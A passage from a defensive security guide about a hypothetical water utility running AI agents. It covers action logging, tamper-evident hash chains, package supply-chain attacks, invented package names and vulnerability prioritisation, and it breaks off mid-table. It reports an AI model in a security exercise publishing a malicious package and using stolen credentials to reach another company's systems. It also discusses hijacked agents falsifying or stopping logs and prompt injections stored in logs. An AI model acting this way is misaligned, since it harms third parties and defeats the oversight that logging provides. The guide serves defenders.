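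The utility can add fields under its own prefix, such as `utility.authority.user` and `utility.approval.id`, so they don't clash with names OpenTelemetry introduces later. Datadog reports that OpenTelemetry has accepted a proposal for organisations to publish their own conventions alongside the central ones. A team of four can manage with a one-page list of field names and their meanings.

### Whether the conventions are stable

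Secondary accounts disagree about the status of OpenTelemetry's conventions. Business Tech Navigator reports that OpenTelemetry has released a stable specification for agent traces. CallSphere's *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions for AI Agents in 2026* (2026) claims that the conventions for client spans, which record calls to a model, left experimental status early in the year.

OpenTelemetry's own documentation supports neither claim. *Semantic conventions for generative AI systems* labels the whole set of conventions "Development". *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* gives the same label to the fields specific to generative AI, but lists a few general fields, such as the server address and error type, as stable.

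Those pages were written before the project moved the conventions to a separate repository, as OpenTelemetry's *Moved* announces. The repository dates from 5 May 2026 and also covers MCP, according to a catalogue copy of its introduction from OpenTelemetry (2026). Wang found that it still carried the "Development" label on 21 August and had no official release. OpenTelemetry's *Posts in 2026* (2026) lists several new software versions between 29 October and 16 November but no release of these conventions, so they were probably still unfinished in mid-November. Operators can check the repository's release list before relying on them.

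Unfinished conventions are usable, but the names they define change. Greptime (2026), a database company, reports that version 1.37 replaced `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`. After such a change, a saved search for the old name finds nothing in new records, and someone could mistake the empty result for a lack of activity. Version 1.41 changed how software names tool-call spans, which Datadog lists as a breaking change.

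An operator may not know which version of the OpenTelemetry format its software uses. Groves, an engineer at Datadog, describes teams that believed they were sending data in the 1.37 format but were sending older or non-standard fields. This mistake is easy to make because, under OpenTelemetry's transition rule, software built for version 1.36 or earlier should keep sending the old names until someone opts in to the new ones. Some products also use competing vocabularies, and Datadog reports that OpenTelemetry now has a converter for two of them, OpenInference and OpenLLMetry.

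The utility should store the version number with every span and check its saved searches after each update. OpenTelemetry's Weaver tool can compare what an agent's software sends with the conventions. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) reports that adding this logging to an agent framework takes substantial engineering time, and describes an attempt to have agents do much of the work under engineers' review. A small operator would do better to buy products that already send these records.

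### Comparing the agent's record with others

The software around the agent can record a tool call, and so can the system that receives the call. A proxy between the agent and its tools, called a gateway, can make a third record.

| Where the record comes from | What it shows best | What it can miss | Who could falsify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's software | What the model read; hand-offs to sub-agents | Calls outside the code that does the logging; whether a change took effect | Anyone who controls the agent's computer |
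| The gateway | Attempted calls, including refusals | Calls that take another route; built-in tools | The gateway's administrators |
| The receiving system | What changed | Calls refused earlier; the reason for a call | That system's administrators |

Snowflake's *Full-Stack Agent Tracing with Cortex AI Gateway* describes the company's own commercial gateway, still in public preview, which records every model or MCP tool call passing through it. Each tool record includes the identity behind the call and a status such as completed, error or denied by policy. The product can also merge these records with the agent's own traces. Any gateway has the basic advantage that it can record a call even if the agent's software has no logging.

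The receiving system has the best evidence of a change, if it checks who is calling. TinyFish cites a security scan of roughly 2,000 MCP servers, all of which lacked authentication. A server without authentication can log only the name the caller gives, and any program can give the maintenance agent's name.

Staff have to check an agent's own account of its work, such as the PocketOS agent's "confession". A closing message like "I have booked the repair of pump 7" may be wrong even when the spans are accurate. Spans are better evidence because ordinary software writes them, but that software often runs on the same computer as the agent. The utility's coding agent can run code, so an attacker who hijacks it might be able to stop the logging or send false spans.

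Staff can compare request counts to find calls that bypass the gateway, as well as unlisted agents. Suppose the utility's gateway receives 30,000 calls from the maintenance agent in a day, refuses 40 and passes 29,960 to the maintenance database. If the database has logged 29,990 calls under the agent's name, 30 of them took another route. When the records disagree about a work order, staff should start from the database's version. The agent's record may be the only one of what the model read, so staff should treat it as unconfirmed and look for supporting evidence elsewhere.

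### Protecting the log from changes

An intruder who can edit the log can hide what happened. So can an agent with too much access, like the patching agent that deleted firewall logs in the scenario from ASD's ACSC and its partners. The first protection is to send each record immediately to separate storage, run by an administrator who does not manage the agents. The agent's account is allowed to add records there but not to read, change or delete them.

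The second is append-only writing, in which the storage system prevents anyone from changing or deleting a record before a set date. This also protects records from an administrator's mistakes, but a password logged by accident stays in the log until that date, so staff would have to replace the password.

A hash chain makes changes visible. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from data, and even a tiny change to the data produces a different one. Let *rᵢ* be record number *i*, *H* the hash function and ‖ the joining of two pieces of data. The program stores with each record the value

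*hᵢ* = *H*(*hᵢ₋₁* ‖ *rᵢ*).

Each record's hash depends on the one before it. If someone alters record 500, its stored hash no longer matches the record, and correcting that hash breaks the link to record 501. But a person who controls the whole store can recompute every hash from record 500 onwards so that the chain looks intact. Someone can also delete records from the end without breaking any link.

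The utility therefore copies the latest hash to an outside service every hour. If an intruder changes records made before the last copy, the log will no longer match the copied hash. Records made since then, up to about 2,000 at the utility's usual rate, remain exposed. Copying the hash every minute would cut that to about 33. The utility also has to check the log against the copied hashes regularly, because tampering goes unnoticed until someone compares them.

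None of this proves that a record was true when it arrived. If a hijacked agent sends a false span, the chain preserves it. A chain also can't reveal a tool call that nobody recorded, or show whether the planner herself used her account. Comparing records from different systems helps detect false and missing entries, so the utility keeps all three.

### Storage, retention and sampling

At 6 kB per record, the utility's 48,000 daily tool calls produce 288 MB a day, or about 105 GB a year. Keeping full-size records from the agent, the gateway and the receiving system would take about 315 GB a year, which fits on one ordinary disk.

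The model's input and output text takes more space, because the software may resend much of the conversation with every model call. If each tool call came with 60 kB of this text, the utility would store 2.9 GB a day, or just over 1 TB a year. It keeps the tool-call records for 12 months, since an intrusion can be discovered months after it began, and the model text for 30 days. Staff who investigate an older incident will know what the agent did but may not be able to see everything it read.

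Larger organisations often save money by sampling, or keeping only some traces. Snowflake, which sells storage for such data, says agent traces are longer and contain more and larger spans than those of ordinary applications, so teams sample or drop data and later find gaps when they need it most. Sampling works well for measuring average speed but badly for security, where a single task may be all that matters. If the utility kept one trace in ten at random, it would have a 90% chance of losing the only trace of a data theft. If the theft took five tasks, the chance of losing all five traces would still be 59%.

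Software can choose which traces to keep when a step starts, but little information is available then. For model calls, OpenTelemetry suggests basing this choice on the operation, provider, model, and server address and port, none of which shows whether the agent will later do damage. Software that chooses after the task ends can keep every trace with a refusal or an error, but the trace of a successful theft may contain neither. The utility can keep every tool call. An operator that can't should keep every call that changes or sends something, along with every refusal and approval, and sample only the simple searches.

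### Secrets and personal data in logs

Software that follows OpenTelemetry's default records the model's name, the amount of text and the duration, but not prompts or tool arguments, because these can contain sensitive data. An operator that accepts the default may be able to see in its log that the email agent looked up a customer, but not which customer.

Recording everything creates a second copy of the customer database, and perhaps of every key an agent came across. The project warns that message fields are likely to contain personal data. TinyFish describes a compromise in which the software stores the content elsewhere and puts only a reference to it in the span.

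The utility records only selected arguments for each tool, such as the case number and customer number, and puts the model text in a separate store that two named people can open. A filter removes passwords, keys and tokens before a record leaves the agent's computer, since later copies are hard to find and delete. Filters usually miss secrets in unexpected formats. Staff can test for this by giving the agent a fake key and an invented customer's phone number, then searching the whole log store for both.

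Personal data also has to be deletable, which conflicts with append-only storage and hash chains. To resolve this, staff store the personal text outside the chain and add only a hash to the chain, computed from the text and a long random number. When the retention period ends, they delete the text and the random number, and the chain stays intact. If the hash were computed from the text alone, someone could recover a deleted phone number by hashing every possible phone number until one matched.

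Logs can carry prompt injections too. A malicious leak report that the maintenance agent read on Monday may still be in the log on Friday, and if staff ask an AI agent to summarise the week, that agent will read it as well. An agent that reads logs needs the same limits as one that reads customers' mail.

### When only the supplier has the log

The email agent runs on the supplier's computers, so its traces are first stored there. The supplier might delete them after 30 days, charge for access or respond slowly during an incident. If the supplier's mistake caused the problem, the utility would depend on the party at fault for evidence.

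The contract should require a daily export to the utility's own storage and list the fields from the table of questions. It should also set a deadline in hours for urgent requests and require notice before the supplier changes the format. If the supplier refuses, the utility can still log what its customer database and mail system do for the agent. These records show which customer the agent looked up and what it drafted, but not which message or instruction led to those actions.

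Even widely used products differ in the data they send. According to OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call*, VS Code Copilot sends traces, metrics and events. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex send metrics and log events, and Claude Code also has traces in beta. Before buying a product, the utility should ask to see a complete exported trace of a real task, preferably one that includes a refused call.

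### The EU's logging duties

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, including events that help to identify risks and monitor how the system operates. Articles 19 and 26 require both the provider and the organisation using the system to keep the logs they control for a period suited to the system's purpose. This period must be at least six months, unless other EU or national law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise.

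These duties do not apply yet. The EU's Digital Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, including critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products under EU safety legislation (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, 2026).

For the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, the high-risk list covers only AI systems intended as safety components in managing and operating the service. The Act's introductory text gives systems that monitor water pressure as an example and excludes components meant solely for cyber security. If the invented utility were in the EU, its three agents would probably fall outside the list, because they draft work orders, replies and code and do not directly protect the water supply. An agent that monitored water pressure for dangerous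 levels could be covered.

Six months of the utility's tool-call records would take about 53 GB, so storage is not an obstacle. Recording the right content could be harder, because the Act also requires human oversight of high-risk systems and OpenTelemetry's conventions have no field for a person's approval. If a supplier says its product "supports OpenTelemetry", the utility still can't tell from that whether the logs would meet the Act.

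### Rebuilding known actions from the logs

To test whether the logs are complete, one person carries out a list of known actions, and a colleague who has not seen the list tries to reconstruct them from the logs alone. The utility uses ten tasks, including an ordinary search, a hand-off to the sub-agent, a refused call, an approved order and a rejected one. A developer also edits a work order by hand, and a script sends one call to a test copy of the database, bypassing the gateway. At least one task goes to the email agent so that the test includes getting records from the supplier.

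The colleague answers the seven questions for each task, 70 answers in all, and must cite a record for each one. Without that rule, people who know the utility well tend to fill gaps by assuming that what usually happens happened this time. "Nobody" is a valid answer to the question about approval only if the approval system's records support it.

Suppose the first attempt produces 59 correct answers. Five of the missing answers concern arguments, which the coding agent's software still leaves out under its default setting. Four concern approvals that the duty manager gave by phone and nobody entered in the approval system. The last two concern the sub-agent, which started a new trace instead of continuing the old one. The utility changes the setting, makes the database refuse an order until the phone approval is in the system, and fixes the hand-off to the sub-agent. Then it repeats the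 test with new tasks.

An empty dashboard can mean either that nothing happened or that the system stopped reporting, according to an OpenTelemetry post on missing data. To tell these apart, the utility has a script make one harmless tool call through each agent's logging path every five minutes. This adds 288 calls a day for each agent, and a missing call shows when the record stopped. Staff should also stop the logging on purpose for ten minutes to test this check.

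Finally, someone changes one old record in a copy of the log and deletes the last hundred records. The hash check should find the changed record, and comparing the log with the externally stored hash should reveal the deletion if that hash covers any of the missing records. Staff repeat the exercise whenever a supplier changes the agent, the gateway or the log format, because any of these changes can remove a field without causing an error.

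## Tracking software packages and spotting malicious ones

When the invented utility's coding agent installs a software package, the action log records the package's name and the time, but not whether the package is safe. A package is a bundle of ready-made code. Developers download most of their packages from public registries such as PyPI (for the programming language Python) and npm (for JavaScript). A dependency is a package that another program needs to run, directly or through other packages.

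### Honest flaws and deliberate harm

A vulnerable package contains a mistake that an attacker could exploit, while a malicious package contains code meant to do harm. Attackers either publish a new package containing such code or alter a legitimate one to include it.

| | Vulnerable package | Malicious package |
|---|---|---|
| When harm can begin | When an attacker finds the flaw and can reach it | Often during installation |
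| Where staff usually learn of it | A CVE record | A notice from the registry, the developer or a security company |
| What staff do | Update it, or block access to the flaw | Remove it and replace every credential it could have read |

Many operators rely on a scanner that compares their installed software with CVEs, the public identifiers of known vulnerabilities. This works for accidental flaws, but a malicious release may never get a CVE, and registries often delete it within hours. If the utility scans every night, a malicious package could be installed at noon, copy the portal's keys and be replaced by a clean version by two o'clock, and the scan would find nothing.

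Some databases also list malicious packages, but these lists are incomplete. eSecurity Planet's *Malicious npm Packages Hit 40,000 Downloads as Advisory Gaps Persist* (2026) reports on eight such packages, some of which had no advisory. The number of victims was probably well below 40,000, because automated systems also download packages.

### A small dependency tree

Suppose the utility's customer portal has these dependencies:

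```
Customer portal 5.2
├── Web framework 3.1
│   ├── Template engine 2.4
│   └── URL parser 1.9
├── Bill printer 2.0
│   ├── PDF writer 4.7
│   │   └── Compression library 1.3
│   └── Font reader 0.8
└── Map viewer 6.5
    └── URL parser 1.7
```

The developers chose the web framework, the bill printer and the map viewer, which are direct dependencies. The other six entries are indirect. If someone finds a flaw in compression library 1.3, the portal may be at risk whenever a customer downloads a bill, although nobody at the utility chose that library. The utility may also have to wait for the PDF writer's developers before it can apply a fix, because the PDF writer might not work with a newer version of the library.

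The URL parser appears twice, so an update to the web framework could fix one copy but not the other. Real dependency trees are much larger. Ilkka Turunen of Sonatype, which sells tools for tracking components, says the average software supply chain has more than 180 external components, according to ITPro's *Cyber Resilience Act*.

### From the lock file to a list of flaws

A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software and their versions. SPDX and CycloneDX are the common formats. The utility uses SBOMs in five steps.

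1. Developers pin every dependency in a lock file, which gives its exact version and a hash of each file. Without one, a rule such as "bill printer 2.0 or later" can produce a different portal every week. With one, the installer rejects any file whose hash differs.
2. The build system generates the SBOM while it builds the portal. A tool that reads only the source code may list what the developers asked for instead of what they got, and a tool that examines the finished program can miss packages that the build has merged into larger files.
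3. A scanner matches the SBOM against a vulnerability database. OSV, a free database for open-source software, lists the affected versions of each package. It also holds records of malicious packages, so staff should check that the scanner uses those too.
4. Staff record whether each flaw affects the portal in a VEX (Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange) statement.
5. The build system makes a new SBOM for every release, and the scanner rechecks the saved SBOMs every day. A component with no known flaws on Monday may have one on Tuesday even if nobody has touched the portal.

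Suppose the portal's full SBOM lists 412 components and the first match finds 23 known flaws. Staff sort them into the four VEX statuses:

| Status | Meaning | Flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Not affected | The flaw cannot be exploited in this product | 9 |
| Fixed | This release contains the repair | 8 |
| Affected | The flaw matters and needs action | 4 |
| Under investigation | Nobody knows yet | 2 |

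A "not affected" statement needs a reason, for example that the portal never calls the faulty function. LiteLLM, an open-source gateway that lets programs use many AI models through one interface, had a critical flaw that affected only operators who had switched on a particular login option. According to LiteLLM, that option is off by default. An operator who had left it off could record "not affected", but the statement would become false as soon as someone switched it on. Each statement should therefore apply to one release and one set of settings, and a statement older than the current release may no longer be true.

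Staff should judge exposure to a malicious package by whether anyone installed it, not by whether an application can run its code (reachability). Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that when attackers put out a bad LiteLLM release in October 2026, their code ran whenever Python started, even if the application never loaded LiteLLM. When someone published a malicious version of a package from the AI company Mistral in May, LiteLLM was not exposed because it does not install that package.

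An SBOM can be incomplete without causing an error. Signs of missing components include a sudden drop in their number and a list with no indirect dependencies. Staff can test the process by adding a harmless package three levels down the dependency tree in a test build and checking that it appears in the SBOM.

### Components that agents add

Agents depend on several things that a package manager may not install, so an ordinary SBOM tool can miss them.

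| Component | What it is | What to record | Why a package scan can miss trouble |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP server | A program that offers tools to an agent | Version and hash; for a remote server, its address and a hash of its tool descriptions | The owner of a remote server can change it without any update at the utility |
| Plug-in | An add-on for the agent's software | Publisher, version, hash and permissions | It may update itself |
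| Skill | A folder of instructions, sometimes with scripts, for one kind of task | Source and a hash of every file | A harmful instruction is plain text and has no CVE |
| Model file | The stored numbers of a model the operator runs itself | Source, format and hash | Some formats can run code when a program opens the file |

An MCP server also has its own dependencies. In April 2026, the security company OX Security disclosed a flaw that made Anthropic's development kit for MCP run any command a program passed to it. LiteLLM used the kit and had to fix its own product, although it says an attacker would first have needed a valid key. An operator whose inventory listed only "MCP server" could not have told whether that server contained the kit.

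The utility can require model files to use a format such as safetensors, which stores data without executable code, though this does not show that the model behaves well. For the other components, staff compare the tool names in the agents' traces with the inventory every week. If a trace includes a tool that no listed component provides, the inventory is incomplete. Staff can test this check with a harmless undeclared MCP server, just as they test the agent inventory with an undeclared agent.

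### Package names that models invent

Language models sometimes make up plausible package names, and a coding agent may then try to install them. Usually the registry returns an error, but if an attacker has registered the name, the agent installs the attacker's code. Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation coined the term "slopsquatting" for this attack, according to *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026).

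The first large study of package names invented by AI models was *We Have a Package for You!*, which Joseph Spracklen and colleagues posted in 2024. They generated 576,000 code samples with 16 models. On average, 5.2% of the packages that commercial models named did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open-source models. The samples contained 205,474 different invented names.

Those figures are now out of date. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the same prompts to five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. The share of invented package names ranged from 3.6% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 5.0% for GPT-5.4-mini. DeepSeek V3.2, the only model with openly available weights, scored 4.8%, which is within the range of the commercial models. Smaller or older open models might still do worse.

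All five models invented the same 104 package names. Outsiders can register only some of these names, but an attacker who registers one could reach users of several AI companies at once.

The November 2026 version of Churilov's study checks names against the live registries and replaces the rates of up to 6.1% given in earlier versions. Those versions counted some correct code as wrong because a Python package can have one name in the registry and another in the code.

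Churilov also checked 2,282 package names that the models had invented and found that about six months later, someone had registered 25 of them (1.1%). At least one of the 25 carried malware. Some of the others may be harmless, since researchers and defenders also reserve names. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware in the past.

For a small operator, the risk from any one installation is low. If the utility's agent asks for 240 new packages a year, about 10 would not exist at a rate of 4%. At 1.1% per name, the agent would request a registered one about once a decade. This estimate is rough. An attacker would choose the names that models invent most often, which raises the risk, but an agent that searches the registry before installing might make fewer mistakes than the models in the study, which had no such help.

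The utility needs a list of reviewed packages, because checking that a package exists does not show that it is safe. Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, tested coding models that run on a user's own computer and found no invented package names in 76% of runs. Half of the names they flagged in the remaining runs already belonged to low-quality lookalikes of well-known projects on PyPI. *PackMonitor* (2026) proposes monitoring package names as the model writes them. But an attacker can get past any method that treats registered names as safe by registering an invented name first.

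### Controlling what gets installed

The coding agent can install any package on an allowlist, and a developer has to approve additions. The developer checks the package's name against the project's own website, and looks at who publishes it and how long it has existed. This keeps the agent from installing a package under a name it made up, but an approved package can later have a malicious release. As with other approvals, very fast ones are a warning sign that the developer may not be checking.

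An internal mirror is a server that holds the utility's own copies of approved packages. It should be the only package source that the agent's egress rules allow. Some mirrors fetch any package on request, which lets in unapproved ones. A mirror may also keep serving a malicious version after the public registry has deleted it, so staff need a way to remove a version quickly. To test the mirror, staff confirm that they can't install a package that isn't on the allowlist and can't reach the public registry directly from the sandbox.

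Install scripts are commands that a package runs during installation. The utility can switch them off in npm, and for Python it can accept only ready-built packages, which need no setup code. A few legitimate packages will then fail because they have to compile something during installation, and developers may switch scripts back on for every package instead of just those few. Staff can check that scripts are off by installing a harmless package whose script tries to create an empty file.

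Switching off install scripts would have blocked the attack on Tensorlake's npm package in October 2026, as Mishcon de Reya's *Shai-Hulud Burrows Into The Software Supply Chain* (2026) describes it. Tensorlake lets developers run AI agents in isolated environments, but the malicious code ran outside them, on the computer where someone installed the package. The code could also wipe a victim's files in some circumstances if someone revoked a stolen token, so staff should disconnect an infected computer before they revoke its credentials. Switching off install scripts would not have stopped the October release of LiteLLM, because its code ran when Python started rather than through an install script.

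### Package compromises in 2026

In March, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, where they were available for about 40 minutes, according to LiteLLM. The security company Hudson Rock analysed a 153 GB archive of data stolen in the attack and linked it to 2,488 company domains. A domain's presence in the archive does not prove that the attackers got into that company's systems. People who ran LiteLLM's ready-made Docker image, which bundles the program with its dependencies, were not affected because the image used pinned versions.

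It happened again on 21 October, when, according to LiteLLM, its own release pipeline "built, signed and published" a malicious version. That version was on PyPI for 104 minutes and in Docker images for 154. Anyone who installed the newest version or downloaded the image labelled "main-stable" in that time was exposed. Such a label can be moved to a new image at any time, so operators should pin the image's hash instead.

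The signature did not help, because a signature shows who released a package, not whether it is safe. Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) describes ten malicious versions of another package that all had valid provenance, a signed record of where and how a package was built. Provenance is more useful if staff compare its contents with what they expect. For example, the build record for the bad LiteLLM image named a source repository that differed from the real one by one hyphen.

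Two days before the second LiteLLM attack, someone used a developer's account to replace files in a command-line tool from the French cloud company OVHcloud. The files were available for 94 minutes, until a customer reported them, according to Help Net Security's *Info-stealing malware slipped into OVHcloud CLI releases on GitHub* (2026). The attacker altered five existing versions, so a lock file that listed only version numbers would not have blocked the malware. Comparing the files with a hash recorded before the attack would have revealed the change, but anyone who installed the tool for the first time that afternoon had no earlier hash to check against.

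In another incident, an AI model published a malicious package on PyPI during an Anthropic security exercise. Anthropic had told the model, Claude Mythos 5, that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave the test environment access. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the package ran on 15 real systems and stayed up for about an hour until PyPI's security systems removed it. One of the 15 was a security company's malware scanner, and the model used credentials from it to reach more of that company's systems. Anthropic says the model had convinced itself that everything was simulated, but also that the lengths it went to were "short of ideal behavior".

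| Incident | Time available | Who was exposed | What would have helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM, March | About 40 minutes | People who installed either version from PyPI | Pinned versions; a waiting period |
| OVHcloud tool, October | 94 minutes | People who downloaded any of five versions from GitHub | Hashes recorded earlier |
| LiteLLM, October | 104 minutes on PyPI, 154 in Docker images | People who installed the newest version or used a moving label | Pinned versions and image hashes; a waiting period |
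| Mythos 5 package | About an hour | 15 systems that ran it | A waiting period; for the scanner, isolation and no useful credentials |

The durations come from the companies concerned or from press reports, and are more certain than the explanations of how the attackers got in. LiteLLM says some of what it wrote on the first day in October later proved wrong. It blamed the March attack on a compromised security scanner in its build system, but BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* examined a sample of build logs and found only the clean version of that scanner. After an incident, an operator should replace all the credentials the package could have read, without waiting for the cause to be established.

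### How long to wait before installing a release

A waiting period makes the installer refuse any release younger than a set age. Some package managers, including pnpm for JavaScript, have a setting for this. All four releases in the table were gone within three hours, so even a one-day wait would have kept three of them out of new installations. It would not have stopped the OVHcloud malware, because the altered versions were already old.

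The utility chooses a seven-day wait because some malicious packages take longer to find. If everyone waited, there would be fewer early victims to report malicious packages. A customer noticed the OVHcloud files, for example. But many discoveries don't depend on ordinary users. Researchers identified the malicious Tensorlake release about 11 minutes after publication, and PyPI removed the Mythos 5 package automatically.

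Waiting to install new releases also delays repairs. FutureSearch, whose engineer was among the first to report the March attack on LiteLLM, became so cautious that it routinely stayed a release or two behind. It then had a billing problem that had been fixed three weeks earlier in a release it hadn't deployed. Delaying security fixes can be worse. LiteLLM warns that attackers with AI agents can use a published fix to work out how to attack anyone who hasn't installed it, and it plans to give organisations fixes for the most severe flaws privately before it publishes them.

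The utility therefore waits seven days before installing ordinary updates and lets the head of IT waive the delay for an urgent security repair. A repair's urgency depends on the flaw and the system it affects. Before granting a waiver, she reads the developer's notice and has a colleague install the release in a sandbox that holds no credentials. The rule is not working if half of all updates get a waiver. Staff can test the delay setting by requesting a package released the day before, which the installer must refuse.

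### What EU and US rules require

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software that can connect to a device or network. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act*. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the problem and a full notification within 72 hours. For a vulnerability, the final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available, and for an incident, within a month of the full notification.

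The duty covers products that were already on the market. It also covers attacks on a manufacturer's release channel, according to Mondaq's *Ready, respond, report*. An incident like LiteLLM's could therefore trigger the duty if it happened to a commercial product. Manufacturers must also tell affected users. Fines for breaking the Act's rules can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, ITPro reports.

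The SBOM duty starts later, on 11 December 2027, with most of the Act's other requirements. Manufacturers will have to draw up an SBOM in a common machine-readable format, but they will not have to publish it, and it need only cover the top-level dependencies. An SBOM for the utility's portal could therefore list just three of the nine entries in the tree and leave out the compression library. Operators who want the full list should ask for it in the contract.

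If the utility were in the EU, these duties would fall mainly on its suppliers. Software that people use only through a browser is not itself a covered product, according to Mondaq's *The EU Cyber Resilience Act's Vulnerability And Incident Reporting Requirements*, so the Act would not cover the customer portal. It would probably cover the pump controllers the utility buys.

US rules are looser, and no general law requires software makers to supply an SBOM. In January 2026 the White House budget office withdrew a government-wide requirement for suppliers to vouch for their development practices, and its memorandum M-26-05 lets each federal agency decide whether to ask for an SBOM. An exception relevant to hospitals is that makers of medical devices that can connect to the internet must include an SBOM when they seek approval to sell them. The US also has no general equivalent of the EU's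 24-hour reporting duty for manufacturers, so a US water utility would have to get both the SBOM and prompt warnings by contract.

### A timed search for one package version

To test the package records, a colleague puts one version of a harmless package in eight places: a test copy of the portal, the coding agent's sandbox, two developers' laptops, an old Docker image, a scheduled script on the billing server, an MCP server and a temporary build machine that is deleted before the test starts. The colleague then names the package and version, and the IT staff have 30 minutes to list every system that contains it.

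The build machine is included because it may have installed a malicious package that is no longer there. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) mentions that after the March attack, volunteers wrote scripts to search build systems for the bad versions. An SBOM of today's systems cannot show what a deleted machine installed last week, so staff also have to search the mirror's download log.

Suppose the first attempt finds five of the eight. Staff miss the Docker image and the MCP server, which have no SBOMs, and the build machine, because nobody thought to check the download log. They generate the missing SBOMs, add the log to their instructions and repeat the test a month later with another package. They also search for a version that the utility has never used. "Nowhere" counts as a correct answer only if every system has an up-to-date SBOM and the download log goes back to that version's release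 date.

The same morning, they ask the suppliers of the maintenance software and the email service whether their products contain the package. The email supplier replies in four hours and the maintenance supplier in 31, so the utility asks for a 24-hour limit for such replies in its next maintenance contract.

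## Deciding which vulnerabilities to fix first

Suppose scans of the invented utility's packages and systems produce 600 findings, each of them one known flaw on one system. At two hours per fix, including tests, its four IT staff would need seven and a half weeks to fix them all if they did nothing else, and new flaws would arrive in the meantime. The staff therefore have to choose which flaws to fix first. Working from the highest severity score to the lowest is the obvious order, but it works badly.

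### What CVSS, EPSS and the KEV catalog measure

Three measures are in common use. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates how severe a flaw is, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates how likely it is to be exploited, and CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog lists flaws that attackers are known to have used.

| Measure | What it measures | What it leaves out |
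|---|---|---|
| CVSS | How easy a flaw is to exploit and how much damage that could do, from 0 to 10 | Whether anyone is exploiting it; whether outsiders can reach this operator's copy |
| EPSS | The probability that attackers will exploit it in the next 30 days | Whom they will attack, and how much harm they would do |
| KEV catalog | Whether CISA has evidence of real attacks | Attacks that nobody has noticed or confirmed |

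Recent KEV entries show why severity alone is a poor guide to what to fix first. Help Net Security's *CISA flags exploited flaws in Palo Alto, Cisco and Ahsay products* (2026) reports that in October, CISA gave federal agencies three days to fix a medium-severity flaw in AhsayCBS, a backup product, the same deadline it set for a flaw rated 9.8 in a Cisco email gateway. An operator that fixed only "high" and "critical" flaws would have left the AhsayCBS flaw unpatched while attackers were exploiting it.

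Attackers can also combine flaws. Help Net Security's *CISA to federal agencies* (2026) describes an attack on Ivanti Connect Secure, a gateway for remote logins, that used three. One of them only let a logged-in user gain more privileges, which may seem minor but becomes more dangerous when another flaw lets an outsider in.

Thorsten Rosendahl of Cisco Talos, a security research group, recommends also considering EPSS, according to Help Net Security's *CISA orders federal agencies to “patch smarter”* (2026). EPSS helps sort flaws that are not in the KEV catalog, but a low probability of exploitation is a weak reason to ignore a flaw. If the utility had 300 different flaws, each with an independent 1% probability, there would be a 95% chance that attackers somewhere would exploit at least one within a month.

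Scores can also be missing. Scanners often take them from the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which NIST runs. NIST fell far behind with its analysis in 2024, so staff can no longer safely assume that the NVD scores every CVE, as the explanation accompanying CISA's 2021 directive *BOD 22-01* said it did. A scanner that treats a missing score as zero will put an unanalysed flaw at the bottom of the list. Staff can check for this by searching for findings with no score and seeing where the scanner ranks them.

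### Faster discovery and slower repairs

CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* quotes a post by two CISA officials, who wrote that AI is "vastly increasing the pace at which new vulnerabilities are discovered". For example, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, in controlled research, found a flaw in the OpenBSD operating system that had gone unnoticed for 27 years.

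The number of flaws known to be under attack is also rising. KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026) counted 324 additions to the KEV catalog in 2026 up to 27 November, compared with 224 in 2025. AI may explain some of the increase, but the count cannot show how much, because it would also rise if investigators got better at noticing attacks.

Petrunov (2026), in *CISA BOD 26-04*, reports that within 24 hours of disclosure, attackers had used 28.3% of the vulnerabilities for which working attack code was public. The figure comes from Action1, which sells software for installing updates quickly. The share for all vulnerabilities would be much lower, because the figure excludes those without public attack code.

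Organisations fully remediated only 26% of vulnerabilities in CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue in 2025, down from 38% the year before, and the median time for a full fix rose to 43 days. CISA took these figures from Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches. Automox, which sells patching software, says the same report found that exploited vulnerabilities were the most common way into a victim's network, at 31%.

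### The four questions in CISA's directive

On 10 June 2026, CISA issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which sets federal agencies' deadlines for fixing vulnerabilities. It replaced one rule that gave agencies 15 days to fix critical flaws in internet-facing systems and another that usually gave them about two weeks to fix anything in the KEV catalog. CISA (2026) gives AI as one reason for the change, since AI may shorten the time between the release of a fix and the first attacks.

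Staff now answer four yes-or-no questions about each finding.

1. **Exposed:** Can untrusted people reach the system over a public network such as the internet?
2. **In KEV:** Does the catalog list the flaw?
3. **Automatable:** Can attackers reliably automate every step, from finding a target to exploiting the flaw?
4. **Total control:** Would the attacker gain full control of the software, or see all the information on the system? If not, the impact counts as partial.

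CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* gives the deadline for each of the 16 possible combinations. "Triage" in the table means a check for signs that an attacker has already broken in.

| | Automatable, total control | Automatable, partial control | Not automatable, total control | Not automatable, partial control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Exposed, in KEV** | 3 days + triage | 3 days | 3 days + triage | 14 days |
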